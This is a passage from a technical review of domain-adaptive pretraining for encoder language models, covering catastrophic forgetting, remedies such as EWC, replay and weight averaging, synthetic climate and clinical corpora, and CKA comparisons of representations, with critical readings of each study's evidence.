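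ModernBERT-large did the opposite, scoring 67.9 before the training, 69.0 after 2.9 billion tokens and 62.3 after 3.3 billion. Chance seems a more likely reason for the drop than the rapid forgetting Peña and Herbold suggest, since the learning rate had already fallen to about a seventh of its peak by 2.9 billion tokens. They also used one seed throughout, and a fifth of their SuperGLUE fine-tuning runs gave ill-defined confusion matrices, which can happen when a model never predicts one of the possible answers.

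Peña and Herbold tested 16 models, and the six general-purpose encoders among them had lost an average of 2.1 points by the end of training. They conclude that general ability stayed essentially unchanged on average, but that average includes next-word models and models built for code, most of which improved.

Arumae and colleagues also found signs that the new text wasn't the only cause of the decline. RoBERTa's average over seven general tasks fell from 88.3 to 84.4 when all of the training text was biomedical, and to 86.2 when most of it was general. More than half of the loss remained with mostly general text, and restarting the training with large steps may have caused much of this remaining loss.

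ManufactuBERT fits this suspicion. Its training text was filtered by topic from a general web collection, so it should have been fairly close to ordinary English. Yet the model's average over the eight GLUE tasks was 4.6 points below RoBERTa's, while it gained only about two points in recognising technical names and one point in classification. Armingaud and Besançon trained it with the large learning rate from the 2020 experiments, ten times the one Rongali and colleagues used. This comparison is rough, because the effect of a learning rate also depends on the number of steps. ManufactuBERT was trained for 17,500 steps of 2,048 passages each, whereas Rongali and colleagues used around 600,000 or more steps of eight passages. Arumae and colleagues' results give more direct evidence. When they used a smaller learning rate in RoBERTa's lower layers, most of the loss on general tasks disappeared.

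### Why moving the weights raises the old loss

The usual explanation of forgetting starts from the weights at the end of general training, $\theta_s$. Domain training changes them by some amount $d$. For a small change, the loss on the source domain is approximately

$$L_s(\theta_s + d) \approx L_s(\theta_s) + g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the source loss at $\theta_s$, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives. If general training has reached a minimum, the gradient is zero and the middle term vanishes. The rise in loss is then

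$$\Delta L_s \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert d\rVert^2$$

with $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which measures the curvature in the steepest direction. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) gives this bound for any network that learns one task after another.

In a network with only two weights, where $H$ has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 0.05$. Moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.0005, a hundredth as much. The increase therefore depends on direction as well as distance. Doubling the distance in the same direction quadruples the increase, which is one reason to expect more forgetting from large steps. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) examines both factors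 in networks that classify images. It recommends training methods that lead to flat minima, where the curvature is low, but warns that flatness may not be enough if the weights still move far.

The approximation holds only near the starting point. According to *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024), methods that rely on it work only while learning stays local. Hundreds of thousands of steps on medical text may move an encoder well outside that region. Large encoders also rarely stop exactly at a minimum, so the gradient term usually remains. And the formula describes masked loss, which doesn't reliably predict scores after fine-tuning. Two of Arumae and Bhatia's adapted models had almost the same perplexity on general text (3.95 and 3.97), but their GLUE averages differed by 2.7 points.

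### Four remedies

The ideal would be to minimize the loss on both domains together, $L_t + L_s$. Often nobody has the original training text, or enough computing time to go through it again. The approximation suggests a substitute for $L_s$ that needs only the old weights and the curvature around them:

$$L_t(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_s)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_s)$$

For BERT's 110 million weights, though, $H$ would have about 12 quadrillion entries. The first two remedies replace it with something small enough to store.

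The L2 penalty treats the curvature as equal in every direction. It replaces $H$ with a single number $\lambda$, so that every weight pays the same price for moving:

$$L_t(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{s,i})^2$$

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own price, $F_i$:

$$L_t(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{s,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_s^{(j)}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}$$

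Here $\ell_s^{(j)}$ is the loss on the $j$-th of $N$ passages of source text. The $F_i$ are the diagonal entries of a matrix called the Fisher information, and an entry is large when small changes to that weight strongly affect the source loss. In the network with two weights, EWC would hold the first weight firmly and leave the second nearly free, whereas L2 would restrain both equally. (Arumae and colleagues describe important weights as having small Fisher values. Their formula is right, but the description has it backwards.)

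Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, derives this penalty and calls it a "quadratic proxy" for the old loss. The derivation ignores how weights interact. It also assumes that the model predicts the old data almost perfectly, because the Fisher information is close to $H$ only in that case. No masked language model predicts that well, because many hidden words have several plausible answers. The penalty is therefore only a rough approximation of an encoder's old loss, and experiments are needed to show whether EWC works on encoders.

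Replay, which Rongali and colleagues call rehearsal, uses real source text. At every step they added a batch of Wikipedia passages and minimized $L_t + 0.1\,L_s$. Because this measures the old loss directly, it still works when the weights have moved far.

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) also needs source text, but uses it only to veto harmful steps. It computes the gradient on the new text, $g_t$, and on the old text, $g_s$. If $g_t \cdot g_s$ is zero or positive, a small step that lowers the new loss won't raise the old one, and the step goes ahead. If the product is negative, the method removes the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the old:

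$$g = g_t - \frac{g_t \cdot g_s}{g_s \cdot g_s}\, g_s$$

For example, if $g_s = (1, 0)$ and $g_t = (-2, 3)$, the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(0, 3)$. A very small step along it leaves the old loss unchanged. Real steps are larger, so the curvature term still adds a little loss each time. The old gradient is also only an estimate, from eight passages in these experiments. With a different eight, the correction might have removed a different part of the update.

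### What the remedies saved

Rongali and colleagues tried all four on the collection of abstracts and hospital notes. The SQuAD columns show how much general ability remained, and the MedNLI columns show how much the medical training still helped:

| Training | RoBERTa SQuAD | RoBERTa MedNLI | BERT SQuAD | BERT MedNLI | DistilBERT SQuAD | DistilBERT MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 76.1 |
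| Medical text, no remedy | 76.3 | 84.0 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 68.4 | 78.3 |
| With L2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 68.9 | 75.8 |
| With EWC | 81.4 | 83.7 | 74.8 | 80.9 | 69.0 | 76.3 |
| With replay | 79.3 | 85.4 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 68.9 | 78.5 |
| With GEM | 76.6 | 84.4 | 72.4 | 78.5 | 67.8 | 78.6 |

The L2 penalty fully restored RoBERTa's SQuAD score, but it erased the MedNLI gain from medical training, leaving accuracy on all three models slightly lower than before that training. Rongali and colleagues tried only one value of $\lambda$, however, and a weaker penalty might have kept some of the MedNLI gain while restoring some of the SQuAD score. Arumae and colleagues tested a similar penalty by removing the Fisher values from EWC, and their biomedical scores were also poor. But the weights in that run ended up very different from the original ones, even though the penalty should have kept them close,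 so something else may have gone wrong.

For RoBERTa, EWC offered the best compromise. It recovered 5.1 of the 5.5 points lost on SQuAD and kept 2.6 of the 2.9 gained on MedNLI. Arumae and colleagues got a similar result with a different training setup. Their EWC models averaged 87.9 and 88.0 on the seven general tasks, close to the original 88.3, and their F1 on the two biomedical tasks was about as high as without EWC. But when they then trained on hospital notes, EWC kept only about half of the gain on clinical tasks.

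EWC also failed to preserve DistilBERT's gain on MedNLI. Rongali and colleagues suggest that a small network has less room to learn while most of its important weights are held in place. That is reasonable, but again they used one penalty strength for every model. (Their appendix gives it as 10,000 in one place and 0.0001 in another.)

The model trained with EWC kept a higher masked-language-model loss on medical text than the model trained without a remedy for forgetting, even where it scored just as well on medical tasks. In BERT, the Fisher values, which weight EWC's penalty, were about a hundred times as large for the last layer as for the other layers. The penalty therefore mainly limited changes to the part of the model that predicts words, which fine-tuning replaces.

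Replay recovered about half of the performance RoBERTa had lost on SQuAD, and its MedNLI accuracy of 85.4% was 1.4 points higher than without replay. It is surprising that replaying Wikipedia text would help with clinical statements. Rongali and colleagues favour the explanation that knowledge of general English is useful for medical tasks too, so a model benefits from retaining more of it. But the replay model also processed twice as many passages, which might have helped regardless of their content. The gain amounts to about 21 of the 1,421 test items, and it didn't recur for RoBERTa when the new text was hospital notes alone (84.4% with replay and 84.5% without), although BERT gained 1.1 points in that setting. Replay at least doesn't seem to hurt performance on the target domain.

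GEM did almost nothing to preserve general ability. With GEM, RoBERTa scored 0.2 points higher on SQuAD than without it, and BERT scored 2.2 points lower. GEM and replay each roughly doubled the computation required, while L2 and EWC added little.

Taking smaller steps in the lower layers takes even fewer resources, because it needs no source text or Fisher values. Arumae and colleagues found that this kept the general average at 87.7, but the biomedical average ended slightly below the original RoBERTa's. The same kind of method raised F1 on ChemProt by 2.6 points in the earlier report but lowered it by 1.0 in the later one. The settings differed somewhat, but a swing that large is a reason to be cautious about any of these single runs.

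### Medical models on general questions

Rongali and colleagues also ran a test in which fine-tuning had no chance to repair the models' general English. They fine-tuned each model on medical labels only and then tested it on the general version of the same task. Models trained on emrQA answered questions from SQuAD (only those with an answer), and models trained on MedNLI judged sentence pairs from SNLI:

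| Training | BERT SQuAD | RoBERTa SQuAD | DistilBERT SQuAD | BERT SNLI | RoBERTa SNLI | DistilBERT SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text, no remedy | 30.7 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| With L2 | 30.5 | 35.0 | 24.3 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 41.2 |
| With EWC | 31.8 | 33.1 | 25.5 | 41.1 | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| With replay | 32.5 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 39.2 | 51.8 | 39.4 |
| With GEM | 29.7 | 27.5 | 23.4 | 38.0 | 42.3 | 37.8 |

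EWC beat training without a remedy in all six columns, and replay beat it in five. RoBERTa, which had forgotten the most on SQuAD, improved the most, by five to eight points. This matters in practice because a model trained on medical labels may also have to process everyday sentences in a hospital's text.

However, all the scores are low. SNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would get about a third right, and the BERT and DistilBERT models did only slightly better than that. The L2 penalty preserved the most general ability in the ordinary retests, but on SNLI RoBERTa scored slightly lower with it than with no remedy. RoBERTa's MedNLI accuracy was also lowest with the penalty, and a model that learned the medical task less well would have less to carry over to SNLI. Rongali and colleagues give no scores for the original models on this test, so it is unclear whether medical training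 had made the models less robust.

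## Experiments that vary the text and the recipe

L2 penalties, EWC and replay change how the model trains on a given set of domain text. Most teams must first choose which kinds of text to use, such as journal papers, web pages or passages generated by another model. *Climate-ModernBERT* compares three such sources and two ways of combining them.

### Three kinds of climate text

The project adapted the smaller ModernBERT to three collections:

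- Academic: 1.28 billion tokens of journal articles, preprints, climate reports and news.
- Web: about 5 billion tokens of educational web pages that contain at least one of 166 climate terms.
- Synthetic: about 20,000 passages that a large generative model, Qwen3.5, wrote from excerpts of the academic collection. The prompts asked for a public-information article, an industry analysis or a piece of environmental journalism.

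The "academic" collection is loosely named, since nearly all of its five million documents are news articles, though about 30% of its tokens before deduplication came from finance, macroeconomics and accounting journals. The size of the synthetic collection is uncertain. The paper reports 0.14 billion tokens, but 20,000 passages of at most 1,024 tokens each would total no more than about 21 million.

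The researchers trained one model on each of the seven possible combinations. Each model made three passes over its text at a constant learning rate, then three more while the rate fell almost to zero. They kept a checkpoint from each phase, which gave 14 models, and made seven more by merging, for 21 in all. They fine-tuned every model on nine tasks, which included judging whether a company's statement treats climate change as a risk or an opportunity, spotting climate commitments and actions, and identifying how extreme weather affected society in old newspaper articles (WXImpactBench). These are the average F1 scores:

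| Training text | Before the rate fell | After the rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 73.5 | – |
| Academic | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| Synthetic | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Web | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| Academic + synthetic | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Academic + web | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Synthetic + web | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| All three | 74.0 | 74.6 |

The best of these models was trained on academic text alone and stopped before the learning rate fell. It gained 1.8 points over the starting checkpoint, mostly on commitments, sentiment and WXImpactBench, and adding any other source lowered the score. In the right-hand column, however, all seven models are within 0.6 points of each other, and academic text ties with web text.

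Most of the averages are over three fine-tuning seeds, and each checkpoint comes from a single run of masked training. On WXImpactBench, the standard deviation of a model's F1 across seeds could reach nearly six points. So the table is fairly good evidence that five billion extra tokens of web text did not improve results on these tasks, and weaker evidence that academic text is the better source.

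The design also weights the mixtures toward web text. Because every model made the same number of passes, 78% of the tokens in the three-source mixture were web text. A mixture with a larger share of academic text might have done better, but the researchers didn't vary the proportions.

### What the synthetic text changed

To test the synthetic passages more carefully, the researchers fine-tuned the academic and academic-plus-synthetic models with the same ten seeds. The table gives the effect of adding synthetic text, in points of F1, on the six tasks where at least one difference was statistically significant:

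| Task | Before the rate fell | After the rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments and actions | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| Type of financial disclosure | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| Specific or vague statement | −1.3 | +2.2 |
| Sentiment | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Climate-related or not | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Nature topics | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Only the harm to the commitments task is clear in both columns. *Climate-ModernBERT* concludes that synthetic text helps with tasks built on formal categories, but the gain on disclosures disappeared in the second phase and the gain on specificity appeared only in that phase. The results from ten seeds make it very likely that these checkpoints differ, but they don't establish that the synthetic text caused the difference, since a second training run on the same text might also have produced a slightly different checkpoint.

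The commitments result, at least, has a plausible cause. The task is to tell real pledges and actions from other talk, and all three prompts asked Qwen3.5 to write about actions, strategies or successful interventions. The passages therefore probably use the vocabulary of climate action heavily without any company promising anything. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by generating passages without those instructions.

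### Averaging separately trained models

Joint training mixes the sources before training. The alternative is to train one model per source and average their weights afterwards. Call the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the weights after training on academic, web and synthetic text $\theta_A$, $\theta_W$ and $\theta_S$. The averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\theta_A + \theta_W + \theta_S}{3} = \theta_0 + \frac{\delta_A + \delta_W + \delta_S}{3}, \qquad \delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

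If a weight starts at 0.50 and the three runs move it to 0.62, 0.47 and 0.53, the averaged model uses 0.54. The result is a single model of the same size that needs no further masked training. The models must share a starting checkpoint. Networks trained from different random weights may use different weights for the same function, so averaging them usually produces a model that doesn't work.

With the final checkpoints, the averaged model scored 76.3 and joint training on all three sources scored 74.6. This is the paper's headline result, and two tasks account for all of it:

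| Task | Starting checkpoint | Joint training | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments and actions | 65.9 | 59.5 | 66.5 |
| WXImpactBench | 20.4 | 24.4 | 33.7 |
| Mean of the other seven | 82.2 | 83.9 | 83.8 |

On commitments, the averaged model barely improved on the starting checkpoint. It beat the jointly trained model because joint training had lowered performance unusually far on that task. On WXImpactBench the averaged model did improve on the starting checkpoint, but the task has 208 test items and the 9.3-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

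There are other reasons to expect a smaller advantage next time. The 76.3 is the highest score among seven merging methods, all scored on the test sets, and the seven averaged 75.1. Averaging the earlier checkpoints instead gave 74.2, against 74.0 for joint training.

Task arithmetic, one of the other methods, normally adds up the three changes and multiplies the sum by a chosen factor, so plain averaging is the same as using a factor of one third. The scores were 76.3 at one third, 73.6 at one half and 75.7 at one. There is no obvious reason why one half should score worst, so chance may well be moving these averages by a point or two.

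Averaging does have the practical advantage that a developer can remove a source without retraining. Leaving out the academic model cut the averaged model's score by 4.0 points, while leaving out either of the others cut it by 1.5, which supports the view that the academic text mattered most. But the average of the web and synthetic models scored about 72.3, lower than either model alone and lower than the starting checkpoint, so averaging can evidently lose what the models learned as well as combine it.

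### The size and direction of the weight changes

The vectors $\delta_A$, $\delta_W$ and $\delta_S$ contain every change that training made, so they offer a way to compare the sources without any task. The cosine of the angle between two of them measures whether training pushed the weights in the same direction:

$$\cos(\delta_i, \delta_j) = \frac{\delta_i \cdot \delta_j}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta_j\rVert}$$

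The three pairs had cosines between 0.06 and 0.18, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. These cosines correspond to angles of roughly 80 to 87 degrees. *Climate-ModernBERT* gives this as a likely reason that averaging worked. If each source changes the model in its own direction, the changes should interfere little when added together.

The explanation is reasonable but lacks a control. Two runs on the same text, with the documents in a different order, might also end up nearly at right angles, and then we could learn little about the sources from the cosines. Values near 0.1 also suggest that the runs had something in common, whether climate vocabulary or just the training schedule, because two random directions in a space of 150 million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. The web and synthetic changes were also nearly at right angles, and averaging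 those two models gave poor results.

The norm of a model's weight change was a poor guide to how useful the change was. The norm was about 43 per layer for the web model and about 16 for the other two, yet leaving out the academic model did the most harm. The web model trained on about four times as much text as the academic model, so its weights had more opportunity to change.

Averaging also makes the weight changes smaller. Three vectors of lengths 43, 16 and 16, nearly at right angles, have an average of length about 17. The averaged model therefore stayed about as close to the starting weights as the academic model did, although it drew on five times as much text. Under the usual account of forgetting, a smaller change should preserve more general ability, but the project tested only climate tasks.

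### Repeated text in a clinical corpus

Synthetic text can also be much less varied than its size suggests. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, examined 2.51 billion tokens that a system of generative models had produced from 167,034 published patient histories. The system extracted diagnoses, relations, and questions with answers, and it often attached the source text to each item. Copies of source text made up 67.5% of the tokens, and repeats of generated text another 11.9%. Only 10.9% was unique text that a model could usefully train on. (Most of the remainder was identifiers and category labels.)

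They then continued the masked training of BioClinical ModernBERT on three versions of this corpus, each cut to 174 million words. One was raw, one had only the copied source text removed, and one had the generated repeats removed too. Lazem and Teahan ran the masked training itself with three seeds, which few studies in this field do. To test the results, they froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier to find disease names in research abstracts:

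| Training text | NCBI-Disease F1 | BC5CDR-Disease F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 67.2 ± 0.3 | 60.3 ± 0.4 |
| Copied source text removed | 68.8 ± 1.9 | 61.6 ± 0.1 |
| All repeats removed | 70.1 ± 1.9 | 61.7 ± 0.2 |

Removing the repeats helped on both datasets, and it also helped when the researchers stopped training after a quarter or half of the steps. This is good evidence that the same amount of training helps more when the text is varied. The difference on rare diseases was small and changed sign between the datasets, although the researchers had expected the largest benefit there because the system produced the most items, and so the most copies, for long and complicated histories.

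Repetition may not be the direct cause of the lower scores. The raw corpus was about 8.5 times as large as the version without repeats, so cutting both to the same length presumably left the raw version with far fewer patients. The practical advice still holds, because anyone with a fixed budget faces this tradeoff. But the experiment doesn't show that training on a history 40 times harms an encoder that has also been trained on all the others.

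The results don't include BioClinical ModernBERT before the extra training, so even the cleaned text may have added nothing. The encoder was also frozen, which tends to make differences between models look larger than they do after full fine-tuning, as Cossu and colleagues' retests showed.

### Protecting the parts that carry general knowledge

EWC penalizes changes to each weight, and it needs some general text to set the penalties. Ke, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting a Language Model While Preserving its General Knowledge*, tried to protect parts of the network larger than single weights, without using any general text. Their method works on attention heads, the components that determine which other tokens each token draws information from. The smaller version of RoBERTa has 144 attention heads.

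They first estimate how much the model depends on each head. They run the same passage through the model twice with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so the two outputs differ slightly. They then measure how sensitive this difference is to the strength of each head. If $g_h$ is a multiplier on head $h$, normally 1, the importance of the head is

$$I_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}\big(f_1(x_n),\, f_2(x_n)\big)}{\partial g_h}\right|$$

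where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two runs and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and, during masked training, multiply each head's gradient by one minus its score. A head with a score of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its gradient. The method also adds a second loss (a contrastive loss), which pushes the model's normal output away from the output it gives when each head is weighted by importance. The purpose is to make the model learn things that the protected heads don't already supply.

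They tested the method on six domains, with one classification task for each and five fine-tuning seeds:

| Masked training of RoBERTa | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6 |
| Ordinary | 76.4 |
| With protection only | 77.1 |
| With random protection and the second loss | 76.4 |
| With protection and the second loss | 78.7 |

The full method gained 2.3 points over ordinary masked training and led on all six tasks. Protection alone gained 0.7 points and scored slightly lower than ordinary training on two of the six tasks. The importance scores seem to carry information, because the second loss did not help when random scores replaced them.

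It's less clear that the method works for its intended reason. Ke and colleagues never retested general ability, so their evidence that the method preserved general knowledge is that target-domain scores rose. As published, the rescaling standardises the importance scores, squashes them to between −1 and 1, and takes the absolute value, so it protects unusually unimportant heads as firmly as unusually important ones.

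Another reason for doubt is that Ke and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. This division mostly cancels a constant factor such as 0.1, so if the scaling is applied before Adam's division, as the formula implies, the weights in a "protected" head would still get nearly full-sized updates.

The same group extended the method to several domains in turn in *Continual Pre-training of Language Models* (Ke, Shao and colleagues, 2023). One RoBERTa trained on restaurant reviews, two kinds of computer science paper, phone reviews, biomedical papers and camera reviews, in an order that alternated between reviews and papers. After each domain, the method updated the importance scores, which now covered neurons as well as heads, and kept the highest score that each unit had received so far. The researchers measured forgetting as the average drop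 on earlier domains' tasks:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\left(A_{k,k} - A_{t,k}\right)$$

Here $A_{k,k}$ is the score on domain $k$'s task just after training on that domain, and $A_{t,k}$ is the score after training on the last domain, $t$. Plain training on one domain after another lost 1.1 points of F1 by this measure and ended with an average of 76.4, the same as six separately adapted models. With protection and the second loss, the scores on earlier domains rose by 1.1 points and the final average was 77.9. Removing protection from the full method lowered performance by 0.7 points and removing the second loss lowered it by 1.4, so the second loss again contributed more.

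EWC almost eliminated forgetting here but averaged only 74.8, much as it tended to limit learning in some of Rongali and colleagues' models. A replay method lost 2.4 points to forgetting, more than plain training did. It stored only 16,400 tokens per domain, about a hundred short passages, so this is hardly a fair test of replay.

### What next-word models add

Researchers now run most experiments of this kind on generative models. These models learn to predict every token in a passage rather than a masked 15% or 30%, and researchers usually test them by asking questions rather than by fitting a classifier. The results suggest what to try on encoders but don't establish what would happen.

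Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions that had continued training on code or mathematics. Instead of comparing averages, they counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards. They subtracted the share that lucky guesses would explain. For questions with $k$ options, with accuracy $a$ before and $a'$ after, that share is

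$$\frac{(1-a)(1-a')}{k-1}$$

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. Behind that 10-point drop, the model may have gone from right to wrong on 15% of the questions and from wrong to right on 5%. Guessing accounts for 2 of the 15 points, which leaves 13 points of forgetting. By this measure, the domain-trained Qwen models showed low to moderate forgetting, which was worse for mathematics than for code and milder in larger models. Some of the measured forgetting reflected scoring difficulties rather than lost knowledge, because the code models sometimes followed an answer with a program or put the answer inside one.

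An encoder with a classification layer can't fail in that way, but the counting method would work well for it. Rongali, Arumae and others report only averages in their encoder retests, and when an average drops by half a point, many more answers could have changed in both directions.

Harmon and colleagues also averaged the 7-billion-weight code model with the general model it came from, hoping to recover what it had lost. Even a small share of the general model made the results worse. They suggest that the two models may have drifted too far apart, or that averaging needs more than two models. Their finding doesn't contradict the climate result, because the climate project averaged three adapted models with each other and measured only target tasks. Averaging an adapted climate encoder with its own starting checkpoint would be a closer comparison and would take only minutes, but the climate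 project didn't do this.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay, which mixes general text into the second stage of training, can improve performance on the target domain itself. They call this stage fine-tuning, though for mathematics and code it used unlabelled text. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens in total, of which only 4 million were distinct target text. When they added replay, they shortened the general training by the same amount, so replay couldn't help simply by adding training steps.

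They measure the benefit of replay by how much more target text training without it would have needed to reach the same loss. With the best share of replay, the 4 million tokens were worth 1.87 times as many for instruction-following text, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replay raised accuracy by up to 2 points on a Basque reasoning test and up to 4.5 points on web navigation, though the replay runs for web navigation also took more steps.

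The learning rate had a larger effect than replay. Kotha and Liang found that the same target text was worth 2.8 to 9.9 times as much when they switched to it before the rate had fallen, within one continuous schedule. This supports the decision to adapt ModernBERT from a checkpoint saved before its rate fell. The climate project never adapted the public release for comparison, so the size of the benefit for an encoder is unknown.

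Replay was only a partial substitute for meeting the domain text early. When Kotha and Liang moved some of the target text into general pretraining, its value rose further, as these multiples over the continuous schedule show:

| Target text | Replay only | Replay and early exposure tuned together |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instruction following | 2.06 | 4.80 |

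Replay helped as much as early exposure could for code, but for instruction following it achieved less than half of the possible gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Once most of the target text had moved to the first stage, replay stopped helping and sometimes made results worse.

Kotha and Liang did not test encoders. Rongali and colleagues did, and found that the benefit of replay on medical tasks was small and inconsistent. Replay may also help less in masked training. Kotha and Liang suspect that it works partly by preventing a model from overfitting a small amount of target text, but masked training already makes a small dataset harder to memorise by hiding a different set of words on every pass. In 2020, TAPT usually helped even with 100 passes over its text.

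Testing early exposure on an encoder would take a lot of compute, because it would mean repeating the general pretraining with and without the domain text. Most teams can't choose early exposure anyway, since they start from a checkpoint that someone else trained.

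## Comparing the network's internals before and after

The climate project's weight-change vectors measure how far training moved a model's weights, but not how it changed the way the model processes text. To study that, researchers give the same texts to two models and compare the vectors that each layer produces. Comparing layer by layer, across all 22 layers in the smaller ModernBERT, can also show where in the network a change occurred, which a task score can't do.

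### A similarity score for two networks

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1. The method measures how similar every text is to every other within each network, then how well the two sets of similarities agree. Comparing the networks' vectors number by number would be misleading, because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order.

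Let $X$ be a table of the first network's vectors, with one row per text, and let $Y$ hold the second network's vectors for the same texts. After subtracting the average from each column, the linear version of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

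Suppose each network represents each of three texts by a single number. The first network gives −1, 0 and 1, and the second gives −1, −1 and 2. Both sets already average zero.

- $Y^\top X = (-1)(-1) + (-1)(0) + (2)(1) = 3$, and its square is 9.
- $X^\top X = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ and $Y^\top Y = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6$, and their product is 12.

CKA is therefore 9/12, or 0.75. With one number per text, this is the square of the ordinary correlation, which is 0.87. The networks differ on the second text, which the first network places halfway between the other two and the second network gives the same value as the first text.

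Multiplying all of a network's vectors by ten, reordering its neurons, or rotating all its vectors together leaves the score unchanged. Some older measures are also unchanged by any other reversible linear transformation of the vectors. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure can't distinguish between networks once each vector has at least as many numbers as there are texts. This is a practical problem for encoders, whose vectors have 768 numbers or more.

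CKA still works with so few texts, but its scores are inflated. With 500 texts and 768 numbers per text, two networks that produced unrelated random vectors would score about 768/(500 + 768), or 0.61, instead of 0. Real encoders' vectors vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers this baseline. Even so, comparing CKA scores with each other is safer than interpreting one alone.

### A detour through next-word prediction

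Touchent and de la Clergerie used CKA to investigate the surprising result that an encoder can adapt better to medical text when most of the adaptation uses an objective other than masked-language modeling. They continued training ModernBERT and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT, in two phases. In the first, each token could attend only to the tokens before it, and the model learned to predict the next one, as GPT-style models do. In the second, which was a tenth as long, they let tokens attend in both directions again and returned to masked training while lowering the learning rate.

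Their comparison models used masked training in both phases, with the same text, computing and learning rates. The French text was mostly medical papers, theses and guidelines, and the English text was papers, medical instructions and hospital notes. These are average F1 scores over eight French tasks, with nine fine-tuning seeds, and 11 English tasks, with five:

| Model and first-phase tokens | Before adaptation | Masked training only | With the detour |
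|---|---|---|---|
| French base, 10 billion | 56.7 | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French large, 25 billion | – | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English base, 10 billion | 74.9 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| English base, 50 billion | 74.9 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English large, 50 billion | – | 77.9 | 78.7 |

For the French base model, the detour more than doubled the gain from adaptation. It scored higher than masked training on all eight tasks. The lead was 6.1 and 4.9 points on two tasks that assign labels to long cancer documents, but only 0.5 and 0.1 points on the two that recognise medical terms. In English, the detour scored higher on seven of the 11 tasks in each of the three comparisons.

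Touchent and de la Clergerie think the English gains are smaller because ModernBERT had probably already seen biomedical papers, whereas ModernCamemBERT had trained on general French web pages. That would fit the earlier results on distant domains. But the French and English tests also differ in task and document length, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. They didn't retest any of the models on general text, so it's unknown whether the detour causes more or less forgetting than masked training.

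Next-word prediction probably helps in part because it gives the model something to learn at every position, while masked training does so only at the hidden ones. To test this, the researchers inserted a medical fact into a French document of up to 8,192 tokens, froze the encoder, and trained a small classifier to detect from its summary vector whether a given fact was there. Accuracy was 62.2% with a phase of next-word prediction and 51.6% with masked training alone, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only about 225 test items, the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same at every document length and position.

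### Two runs that differ only by chance

Touchent and de la Clergerie ran 500 medical texts through the two adapted versions of the French base model to see what the detour had changed internally. They averaged each layer's token vectors into one vector per text and measured the divergence between the models as one minus CKA. Overall, the detour model and the masked model diverged by 56.5%.

That effect looks smaller beside their control, which compared two masked models trained on the same documents in the same order. The models differed only in their seed, which determined the hidden tokens and the neurons randomly switched off during training, yet they diverged by 49.7%.

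Chance alone therefore produced a divergence nearly nine tenths as large as the one between the two methods. Divergences aren't additive, so this doesn't mean that chance caused nine tenths of the difference. Without the control, though, a reader might have attributed the whole 56.5% to next-word prediction. Any comparison of an encoder before and after domain training has the same problem if it uses only one run. A low CKA score shows that the vectors changed, but a second run on the same text might have changed them quite differently.

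The control uses only one pair of seeds, so it's unclear how much the 49.7% would vary with another pair. The paper also gives no separate task scores for the two masked models. If they perform equally well, two encoders can differ by half of the scale and still be interchangeable in practice.

To find where the methods really differ, Touchent and de la Clergerie divided the divergence between methods by the divergence between seeds, one layer at a time:

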